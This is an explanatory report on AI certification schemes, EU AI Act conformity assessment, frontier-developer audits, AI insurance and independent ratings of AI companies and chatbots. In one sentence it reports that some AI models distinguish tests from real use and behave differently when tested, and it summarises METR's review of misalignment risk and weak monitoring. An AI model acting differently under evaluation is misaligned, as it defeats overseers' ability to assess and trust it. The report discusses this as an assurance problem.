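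The researchers argue that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than detailed reporting, because people who had only accuracy scores and faced three lemons earned as much as people who had full information and faced nine. But these groups differed in the number of lemons they faced as well as the information they had. The study tested both kinds of disclosure in the market with nine lemons, and there full information added about three correct answers out of ten, while accuracy scores alone made no clear difference. The results support simple labels in markets where most products are decent, but give no reason to prefer them where most products are bad and fuller information is available.

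The lemons were also unusually bad. Every question had two possible answers, so a system that is right 15% of the time does much worse than a coin toss, and anyone who knew this could do the opposite of what it advised. A poor AI product is more likely to be slightly less accurate than its rivals, or to fail only on unusual cases. Those flaws would be harder to notice than the ones these participants missed, though each mistaken choice would also do less harm.

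The experiment tests only the buyers' side of Akerlof's model. In the model, buyers know the average quality of what is on sale and offer less as it falls. The participants never learned the average quality, and many kept using the market when they would have done better without it. If buyers of real AI products behave the same way, sellers of bad systems could keep their customers for a long time, and users would bear most of the losses.

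The sellers in this market were simulated by software and could not change their prices, improve their systems or leave. The experiment therefore shows that honest information helps people choose among existing AI systems, but it did not test whether disclosure would lead developers to build better ones.

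## AI standards and certification in operation

AI developers can already choose between several kinds of outside certification. ISO/IEC 42001, one of the best known, covers how a company manages its AI and involves no product testing. The European Union's AI Act will require an assessment of each AI system sold for certain sensitive uses, but developers will do most of these assessments themselves. Under a few voluntary schemes, outside assessors examine the product. The first two certificates under one of these schemes, UL 3115, were issued in March 2026.

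| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's processes for managing AI | A certification firm that the company hires |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An AI system and its developer's quality management | Usually the developer, sometimes an approved outside body |
| UL 3115 | A product containing AI | UL Solutions |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI system, judged on ethical criteria | Outside assessors |
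| Digital Trust Label | A digital service | An outside auditor |

### Certificates for companies and for products

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard like ISO 9001, with requirements for policies, roles and processes. If a company sells software that sorts job applications, for example, the auditor checks that the company has assessed the software's risks, put someone in charge of them and kept records, but does not run applications through the software to count its mistakes. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Anthropic had all announced certificates by January 2025.

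UL 3115 is used to assess individual products. UL Solutions published it in October 2025 as an "outline of investigation", a set of criteria that the company itself writes when a technology has no established UL standard. According to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, assessors consider the product's intended use and factors such as robustness, data handling, transparency and human oversight. A product that passes may carry a UL mark.

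The first two certificates went to products with fairly narrow uses. One is software from Qcells that forecasts energy supply and demand for data centres and advises their operators. The other, from Omniconn, monitors and controls equipment in large buildings. UL Solutions (2026) announced that its assessments had confirmed both products' robustness and reliability, but did not publish error rates or say how many applicants had failed. Two certificates are too few to show whether the standard is demanding.

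UL Solutions writes the criteria for the UL 3115 certificate, does the assessment, and also sells training and advice on AI safety. No group with money at stake reviews these certificates the way insurers reviewed UL's early findings.

IEEE, an engineers' association, runs a certification scheme called CertifAIEd, in which assessors judge an AI system on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, count it among the schemes closest to what they want, but question whether companies have enough reason to adopt it and whether it could work on a large scale. They consider the Swiss Digital Trust Label the only scheme they reviewed that both gives consumers a recognised mark and has documented value in procurement.

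### Europe's rules and the missing standards

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by what it is for. Hiring, education, credit and law enforcement are on the list, and so are safety functions in products such as medical devices. The developer must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and must show that it has done so before it sells the system. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who does this conformity assessment:

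| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The developer |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the developer fully applies official standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometrics, if those standards are missing or the developer applies only part of them | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the existing product law requires |

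A notified body is an assessor that a national authority has approved. Developers may choose any notified body, though letting companies choose their own auditors worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat. A public authority instead assesses biometric systems used by the police or by immigration and asylum authorities.

Developers of software that sorts job applications therefore assess its compliance themselves before it goes on the market. They must document the assessment, and regulators can inspect the documents and impose fines. But the software will carry the same CE mark as a system that a notified body has examined, except that the examined system will also have the body's identification number beside the mark. Few buyers are likely to look for this number, given that the British participants in Blösser and Weihrauch's experiment approved of self-declaration as much as of a commercial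 audit.

The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

An assessment also needs a standard to measure against. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but developers and regulators could disagree about what that means. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to turn the requirements into detailed technical standards. When they publish one, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a developer who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

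The work ran so late that in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the final vote on a standard if national members had supported it at the enquiry, an earlier consultation stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry are not addressed until the standard's next version. Developers get a standard to work with sooner, but the first version may contain faults that experts have already pointed out.

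The first of these standards, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It describes the quality management system that the Act requires of developers, including governance, documentation and control of the AI system over its life. Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can use a table in the standard to match their existing processes to the Act's requirements, according to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026).

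The first official standard for high-risk AI, like ISO/IEC 42001, covers companies' processes. The standards for the systems themselves are taking longer. In May 2026 the risk management standard was still a draft out for enquiry (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The cybersecurity standard reached the same stage that month, and its publication is listed for January 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*). Completing the standards could reduce outside checking of biometric systems, because developers have to use a notified body until the standards exist and may assess themselves afterwards.

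The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the postponement to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

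Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on sale by then are exempt from the requirements unless their developers substantially modify them. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption covers a whole product model, so a developer that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. In 2029 an employer could be comparing two similar products, only one of which has needed an assessment. The exemption also gives developers a reason to release systems before the deadline and then avoid large changes, including improvements.

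### The argument for certifying results

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues wrote for the Digital Trust Council and the Council published in July 2026, argues that all of this misses what buyers most want to know, which is whether an AI system does more good than harm. It starts from Akerlof's market for lemons. Buyers cannot tell a careful developer from one that uses the same language in its marketing, so the careful developer cannot charge more and gets little back for what it spends on safety.

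Investors have the same difficulty. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, of whom 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought their firm had expertise in the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and survey respondents may overstate their interest in responsibility, but the last two figures are low for people whose job is to evaluate companies.

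According to the paper, publishing more information does not solve the problem, because a developer that documents its system's weaknesses can expose itself to competitors, regulators and lawsuits, risks that a less open developer avoids. This is a plausible reason why the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described, which depends on disclosure carrying no penalty, has not happened in AI.

The next premise is that existing tests measure the wrong thing. Developers and researchers mostly test a model's answers before release, but patients and job applicants are affected by what happens when a particular hospital or employer uses the system. That also depends on staff, safeguards and the people it affects. A system can score well in tests and still do harm in a workplace where nobody has time to check its advice.

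The paper also argues that the field measures harm and neglects benefit. Once a company has reduced the risks to an acceptable level, nobody asks it to show that the product helps, so the legal minimum becomes the goal. For example, an AI tutor could pass every safety check without teaching children anything.

To show that no existing scheme fills the gap, Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten of them. These include laws, international principles, a set of safety tests and companies' own toolkits. They rated each scheme strong, partial or none on several dimensions, four of which appear here for seven of the ten:

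| Scheme | Evidence of impact | Assurance | Covers the whole life of the system | Signal to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Strong | Strong | None |
| NIST risk framework (US government guidance) | Partial | Partial | Strong | None |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |
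| HELM Safety (a set of tests from Stanford) | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | None | Partial | None |

Six of the ten schemes send no signal to the market, and none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. The second finding is stronger because anyone can check it by reading the rules. The first depends on ratings, which involve more judgement. For example, the AI Act is rated "strong" for assurance, although developers will assess most high-risk systems themselves. Anthropic and others have announced their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to customers, but that standard is rated "none" for its signal to the market.

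Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that AI needs certification with several tiers, run by a certifier independent of the AI industry. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that responsible developers already have, such as safety tests, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence that the deployed system does some good. Buyers would have to be able to use the results to compare one system with another.

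They accept that buyers might ignore such a certificate and choose on price or convenience, so they propose building it into decisions that companies cannot avoid, such as government purchasing, insurance and investors' checks. Some states are already moving in this direction. In June 2026 Connecticut created a pilot programme for independent organisations that will verify whether AI systems meet goals set by the state.

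### What medicine, LEED and SOC 2 show

The paper takes its tiers from medicine, where doctors rank expert opinion lowest, observational studies higher, and randomised trials and reviews of many trials highest. The same ranking could work for hiring software. At the lowest tier, the developer would document its tests. At a higher tier, employers would compare the people they hired before and after buying the software. For the strongest evidence, an employer could interview a random sample of the applicants the software rejected and measure how many deserved a job, which buyers otherwise never observe.

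Drug companies run large trials because regulators will not approve a drug without evidence that it works, not to impress the market. The example shows that tiers of evidence are practical, but it is much weaker evidence that companies will pay for the top tier voluntarily.

LEED rates green buildings by awarding points for energy, water, materials, indoor conditions and site, and the total earns a building one of four levels. Papakonstantinou and colleagues admire this system because an owner can start with an imperfect building and has a reason to improve it, while buyers see a simple grade. They do not discuss whether LEED buildings save energy.

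*Do LEED-certified buildings save energy? Yes, but…* (Newsham, Mancini and Birt, 2009) examined measured energy use in 100 LEED-certified buildings. On average, they used 18–39% less energy per unit of floor area than similar conventional buildings. But between 28% and 35% of them used more, and buildings with higher LEED levels did not use noticeably less energy. Scofield's reply, *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy? Not really…* (2009), reanalysed the data and found no overall saving after counting the energy that power stations lose in generating electricity.

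One likely reason is that LEED awarded most of its energy points for a building's design, before anyone had worked in it. An AI certificate based on tests before release would have the same weakness, which supports the paper's case for measuring results. But the points system is a problem for the paper's case, because adding up points across categories lets a hiring system make up for poor evidence of fairness with excellent documentation and security. A certifier can prevent this by setting a minimum score in every category, but then fewer products pass and the scheme loses some of the flexibility that makes LEED attractive.

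SOC 2 is an American auditing standard for companies that handle other firms' data. An accountant examines the company's security controls and writes a report. No law requires the report, but it spread through supply chains after large customers began to refuse suppliers without one. This is the best of the three precedents for how a voluntary scheme can take hold. A large buyer of AI, such as a hospital group or a government department, could do more to spread a certificate than millions of consumers who only half notice a label.

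The audit that spread, however, was an audit of processes. A SOC 2 report describes a company's controls and whether it followed them, and a company with a clean report can still lose its customers' data. The closest equivalent in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, the scheme that scored "none" for both impact and market signal. Buyers tend to like these certificates because they are easy to request and file. If AI follows the same path as SOC 2, demand from large customers will probably spread process certificates first, and buyers may never require the evidence of real benefit that Papakonstantinou and colleagues want.

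### Where AI differs from other certified products

A fire door stays the same after it leaves the factory, but developers keep changing AI systems. Suppose an assessor certifies that a chatbot reliably refuses to recommend dangerous doses of medicine. The developer then updates it every month, and each update has a 5% chance of breaking this behaviour. The chance that it still works after a year is

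0.95¹² ≈ 0.54,

so by then the certificate is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

The AI Act deals with this by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count, so a system can keep learning from new data within the limits examined then. The difficult cases are small updates that nobody expected to matter. A certifier could handle those by rerunning its tests automatically after each update, which costs much less for software than for fire doors. Frequent change is therefore a reason to design certificates differently, but it doesn't rule them out.

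A dishwasher has one job, while people use the same chatbot to write code, plan meals and ask about chest pain. An overall score can hide a serious weakness in one of these uses. If a system answers 98% of ordinary questions correctly but only 60% of medical ones, and one question in 20 is medical, its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%.

That looks excellent to everyone, including the person with chest pain. The obvious remedy is to certify each use separately, as the AI Act and UL 3115 each do in their own way. The German participants in the conjoint experiment by Kahdan and colleagues also preferred certificates for the application when the stakes were high. But the developer of a general chatbot cannot list every use, let alone pay to certify each one. Certification will therefore suit an X-ray reading system better than a chatbot that a patient consults at home.

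Experts also disagree about what to measure. Everyone involved in crash tests wants the driver to survive, but fairness in hiring is harder to define. If 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified and 30 of 100 from another, software that makes no mistakes would select 50 from the first group and 30 from the second. It treats every qualified person alike, but it fails any test that requires equal selection rates. To pass, it would have to reject qualified people from the first group or accept unqualified people from the second. A certifier must choose one definition of fairness, and technical skill can't determine which is right.

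Papakonstantinou and colleagues would let the communities that a system affects help decide what counts as a benefit. This would make the choice more legitimate, but communities may choose differently, which would leave buyers unable to compare certificates. The choice of measure also influences what developers build. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies compete on published test scores. Keeping the test questions and their weighting secret brought scores closer to users' satisfaction for most tests, but moved them further apart for a few. Although this is only a simulation, it gives certifiers a reason to check even secret tests against users' experience.

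Some AI models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested, so an assessor also needs evidence of how the product behaves with ordinary customers.

These differences matter least for a system that does one job, changes rarely and produces results that people can count, such as software that finds tumours in scans. Older certified products are a good comparison for such a system. For a general chatbot that changes every few weeks, certifiers can vouch for much less, perhaps only that particular safeguards worked on a particular date.

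### Auditing the companies that build the largest models

A product certificate would miss some of the risks of advanced AI. For example, someone could steal a model, or a developer could use a dangerous one internally before releasing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes audits of whole companies that develop frontier models, meaning models no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, such as how a company trained its models and what its managers decided. They would give the full report to the company's board and publish a summary.

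The proposal has four assurance levels, so that readers know how much an audit can support:

- At level 1, which matches the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
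- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

The levels are unusually candid, because they imply that no AI audit available today can rule out serious deception by the company. But a journalist or customer may see "audited" and overlook "level 1", much as buyers may overlook whether a CE mark has a number.

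Brundage and colleagues borrow several safeguards from finance and other industries. Auditors would disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and expire when they stopped being true. Brundage and colleagues also call for alternatives to having the audited company pay, but do not settle on one in their main proposal. The Gujarat experiment suggests that changing how auditors are paid should be a high priority, together with repeat checks of their work.

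Some of the paper's authors work for organisations, including UL Solutions, that assess AI models or sell certification and could gain business if audits became common. Audits may still be needed, but developers and governments should also hear from the people who would have to pay for them.

Developers that expect a bad result can decline a voluntary audit. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster says this is the first such requirement in any US state. A compulsory audit avoids the adverse selection that brought bad websites into TRUSTe's membership, but it does not ensure that auditors are honest or have enough access. It also creates sudden demand for a profession that hardly exists, and inexperienced auditors may only check that the required documents are on file.

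Britain is starting with the auditors. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) plans a code of ethics and a description of the skills that AI assessors need, both as steps towards a professional qualification. It also plans an £11 million fund for new methods of assessment. This approach is slower than ordering audits by a fixed date, and Britain will have made less visible progress by 2028. But an assessor's work is also a credence good, which buyers struggle to judge even after they have bought it, and a qualification would give them some way to tell competent assessors from firms that merely advertise the service.

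The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, says in *Assessing AI* (2025) that for an assessment to be useful, its scope and the assessor's independence must fit its purpose. An engineer inside the company may be the best person to find a fault early, because they know the system and can fix it the same day, but they are the wrong person to reassure the public. An open-ended search can find problems nobody expected, but it cannot be the basis for a pass mark because two teams would search in different places. By this standard, a company's internal testing can be good but is not suitable as proof of safety.

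### Will insurers set the standards?

Some people expect insurers to do for AI what they did for electrical goods, by charging more to insure dangerous systems and refusing to cover the worst. The AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance, has built its business on this idea. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers.

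Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is a more recent test of the idea than the fire insurers of the 1890s. Its supporters hoped for years that insurers would push companies into better security. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a paper for the British think tank RUSI, concluded that it had not yet lived up to this hope. Insurers lacked good data on which precautions worked. They were also competing for customers, and an insurer that asks many difficult questions can lose business to one that asks fewer.

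Price differences alone give companies little reason to change. If a firm that pays $20,000 a year for cyber insurance could earn a 10% discount by spending $50,000 on better security, it would take 25 years to recover the money. Refusing cover is a much stronger threat, and cyber insurers eventually used it. After a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, the average price of cover in the United States was 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, according to the insurance broker Marsh. Many insurers began to insist on basic precautions, such as a second step when employees log in. So insurers can raise standards, but these insurers acted only after large losses, and the measures they demanded were ones security experts had recommended for years.

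AI insurers would have even less data. If one customer in 1,000 makes a claim each year, an insurer needs about 100 claims, or a year of data on 100,000 customers, to estimate the rate to within roughly 10%. By then, most of those customers would be using newer models. Losses may also arrive together. If a thousand companies build their customer service on the same model, one bad update could produce a thousand claims in a week, and an insurer cannot spread that risk by signing up more companies that use that model.

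Insurers can also respond to a risk they don't understand by refusing to cover it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These exclusions could improve products only indirectly, if companies that lose their cover seek a separate AI policy and insurers require an audit before selling them one. AI insurers would then have some of the power that fire insurers had, provided that customers or the law require insurance. Otherwise, a developer that fails the audit can go without insurance.

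## Independent ratings of AI companies and products

Outsiders can grade an AI developer without its consent, whereas a voluntary certificate requires the developer to apply. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which had answered its questions. Because the companies neither choose nor pay such a rater, it avoids the conflict of interest in the issuer-pays model, but it has to rely mostly on information they choose to publish.

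### From 37 indicators to one letter

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, which range from scores on safety tests to military contracts. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers and news reports, and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then graded the companies.

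Anthropic's B in the governance domain shows how the grading works. The domain has four indicators: the company's legal structure, whether it publishes a whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how it has treated staff who raised concerns. Each reviewer reads the evidence, decides how much each indicator matters, and gives one letter for the whole domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0) and averages them.

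| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic's grade | Lowest score for that grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

The overall score is the average of the six domains. Using the lowest score for each grade gives

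(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55.

Anthropic's published score is 2.66, presumably because some of its domain averages were above the minimum for their letter grade. A B− starts at 2.7, so Anthropic got a C+, the highest grade of the nine companies.

Small differences decided some of the other grades. OpenAI got a C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have earned a C+. xAI failed with 0.65, when 0.7 would have earned a D−. The institute keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential, so a C could mean that they all agreed or that one gave an A and another an F. Without knowing how much the reviewers disagreed, readers cannot tell whether such small gaps mean anything.

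Donations fund the institute, and it has its own political aims. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If every indicator in a domain had equal weight, these two would make up only about 3% of the total score, too little to explain the difference between a C and an F.

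### Points for disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured only how much developers disclose about their main models. The index, which began at Stanford, has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each: 34 cover what went into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects.

Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. Most of the scorers work at universities. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025 and left the project then. A colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

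IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. That fall probably overstates how much disclosure declined, because the team made the test harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some companies did disclose less, though. For example, AI21 Labs reported its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

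A developer gets a point for publishing an evaluation of its model's risks, even if the results are alarming. If it does not have a figure, such as energy use, it can still get a point by saying so and naming the supplier that does. IBM's score of 95 therefore means that a buyer can learn a great deal about its model, but it does not measure whether the model is safe.

### Tests of the products themselves

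Common Sense Media, a US non-profit known for reviewing films and games for parents, tests chatbots as a child or teenager might use them and gives each a risk level, from minimal to unacceptable. In 2025 it rated Claude minimal risk, ChatGPT moderate, and the versions of Google's Gemini for under-13s and teenagers high. It rated Meta AI and the companion service Character.AI unacceptable for minors. Claude's rating assumed adult users because Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use it.

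Common Sense Media has worked with OpenAI on guidance for families since 2024, and in January 2026 the two backed the same California ballot measure on children and AI. Parents should be able to see this connection beside ChatGPT's rating, though it does not show that the rating was too favorable.

In 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation that relies heavily on members' subscriptions, asked six AI tools 40 questions on subjects such as money, law and travel. Perplexity came first with 71%, ChatGPT scored 64% and Meta AI came last with 55%. One question misstated the annual limit on tax-free savings as £25,000 instead of £20,000, and ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not point out the error.

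The quality of a chatbot's answers can vary from day to day, so a single round of questions may not be representative. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers to 22 questions for accuracy, openness about sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political subjects. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots gave outdated figures or described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

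### A ranking that companies could practise for

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a question, sees responses from two unnamed models and picks the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores much as chess federations rate players. The Future of Life Institute uses the ranking to help choose which companies to grade.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies, which could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result would raise a company's score even if all the versions were identical. If chance variation in the votes gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models will score, on average, about 20 points above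 its true level.

The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 models that anyone can download had together received about 30%. A developer with more of this data can train its models on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. In one experiment, adding such data improved a model's results on a related test by up to 112%.

Arena's operators replied that any developer could test models before release, that they had announced this policy a year earlier, and that each company chose how many models to submit. They disputed the figures for open models and pointed out that the 112% gain came from a separate, fixed set of questions, not from Arena. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and Arena has since become a company that sells evaluations to developers.

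The reply is right that the 112% does not show how far a model would climb in Arena, and new votes after release should gradually correct a lucky score. But a rule that lets everyone hide bad results still helps those who can make the most attempts. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, reached second place. The version Meta released to the public later ranked 32nd. Arena's operators said Meta had not done what they expected of developers, and they tightened their rules.

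### Do raters agree?

Eight companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and the transparency index:

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency rank among these eight, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 1 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 3 |
| Google | C (2.01) | 2 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 5 |
| Alibaba | D− (0.87) | 6 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 8 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 4 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 7 |

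The two indexes rank the companies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (identical orders would give 1, and unrelated ones about 0). This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both indexes rely mainly on public documents, so a company that publishes little does badly in both, however careful it is in private. DeepSeek's rank differs most, probably because it earns transparency points for letting anyone download its models but has no published safety framework.

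A company and its products can receive quite different ratings. Google ranks third in the AI Safety Index, yet Common Sense Media rated its chatbot for teenagers high risk. A parent and a government buyer could reasonably use different ratings, because a company may plan well for catastrophic risks and still sell a product that is unsuitable for a 14-year-old.

Two tests of the same ability can give opposite impressions. On 28 August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had given misinformation when asked about fake images and false claims circulating online. Two days later, Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. The choice of claims may explain the difference. Full Fact tried some claims before it had written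 about them, and a chatbot that searches the web can answer more easily once someone has published a correction. But the chatbots also made mistakes after Full Fact had written about the claims, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

### Do scores predict harm?

Data on road deaths support crash-test ratings, but no AI rating yet has comparable evidence behind it. The AI Safety Index is hard to test against real-world outcomes because its grades already take past incidents into account. In July 2026, xAI failed the index's domain on current harms partly because people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of others, including minors. The grade therefore cannot count as a prediction of that misuse.

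A fairer test would compare earlier grades with later incidents. The December 2025 edition gave xAI a D and placed it fourth of eight companies, and the Grok scandal broke within weeks. The low grade was a warning, but the ranking was not much help because the four companies below xAI had no comparable scandal that winter. One case proves little either way. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over users' deaths despite being near the top of the index, but they have far more users than most of the others. Without usage figures, nobody can tell whether their products are more dangerous per user.

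AI Clear, a start-up that rates companies' transparency about AI, is designing a study to check whether firms that faced enforcement over AI from 2022 to 2025 score below a B in its ratings, according to Pulse 2.0's *AI Clear*. This would be a weak test because the rater may already know about past enforcement, and because if most companies score below a B, most of the punished ones will too. A more convincing test would be to publish the scores now and count enforcement cases over the next three years.

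### Have companies changed anything?

The best evidence that ratings have changed how AI companies behave comes from the transparency index. Its first edition, in 2023, used information that was already public. For the second, 14 companies submitted reports, and on average each disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 indicators. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used. The index is very likely the reason for these disclosures, since companies made them in reports written for it.

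The effect did not last at every company. In 2025 the researchers approached 23 companies and only seven agreed to submit reports, half as many as the year before. One that declined said its team was too busy. Mistral, which had taken part in 2024, did not submit a report, and its score fell by 37 points. Meta submitted one, but its score still fell by 29 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest American developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one, which would explain why five of them scored in the middle.

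It is harder to show that safety grades have changed companies' conduct. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index after publishing a fuller safety framework, but approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States may have prompted that change. Since the index began, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They evidently preferred bad grades to keeping those promises while competitors carried on.

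Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, about seven months after Common Sense Media rated companion chatbots unacceptable for them. The company was also facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users, which were probably a stronger reason. Arena's ranking of models seems to have had a more direct influence, since Meta built a version of its model that did well in it. Companies compete for a place in the ranking because customers and investors watch it, though it rewards answers that people like.

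### What an assessor with access can add

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, saw material that public raters cannot see. In October 2026 it published a review of part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

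METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards and training. This conclusion needs to be rechecked often because each new model may be more capable. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Even with unusual access, METR could judge the strength of Anthropic's argument but could not establish that the models were safe.

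Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A rater working only from public documents would have missed this. The AI Safety Index had given Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, its best grade in any domain.

Readers of METR's review have to trust its account of examples they cannot see. They have some reason to, because METR says it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models.

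### Ratings and seals for sale

AIQA Global, a Chicago company, began selling its AIQ score in April 2026. The score measures how well an organisation manages its AI, using 250 data points based on sources such as the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. AIQA Global (2026) calls itself the first independent firm to rate AI governance, and clients can be rated without revealing details of their models or training data. A good score may therefore reflect well-run committees and staff training, but it does not measure whether the AI gives correct answers.

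*A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) reported that James Malackowski and his son Chase founded AIQA. Vedder, AIQA's first law-firm client, wanted guidance and a way to show its own clients that it manages AI well. Vedder chose AIQA and presumably paid for the assessment, which would make this an issuer-pays arrangement. AIQA can also refer clients with security weaknesses to a partner firm, SecureSky. No public evidence shows that AIQA earns money from these referrals, but if it did, it would have a reason to find such weaknesses.

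AIQA scores companies from 0 to 200, with 100 as the average, and compares them only with others in the same industry. This requires a good number of rated companies in each industry. When Vedder signed up, there were no other law firms to compare it with, so its clients would have learned very little from a score of 120.

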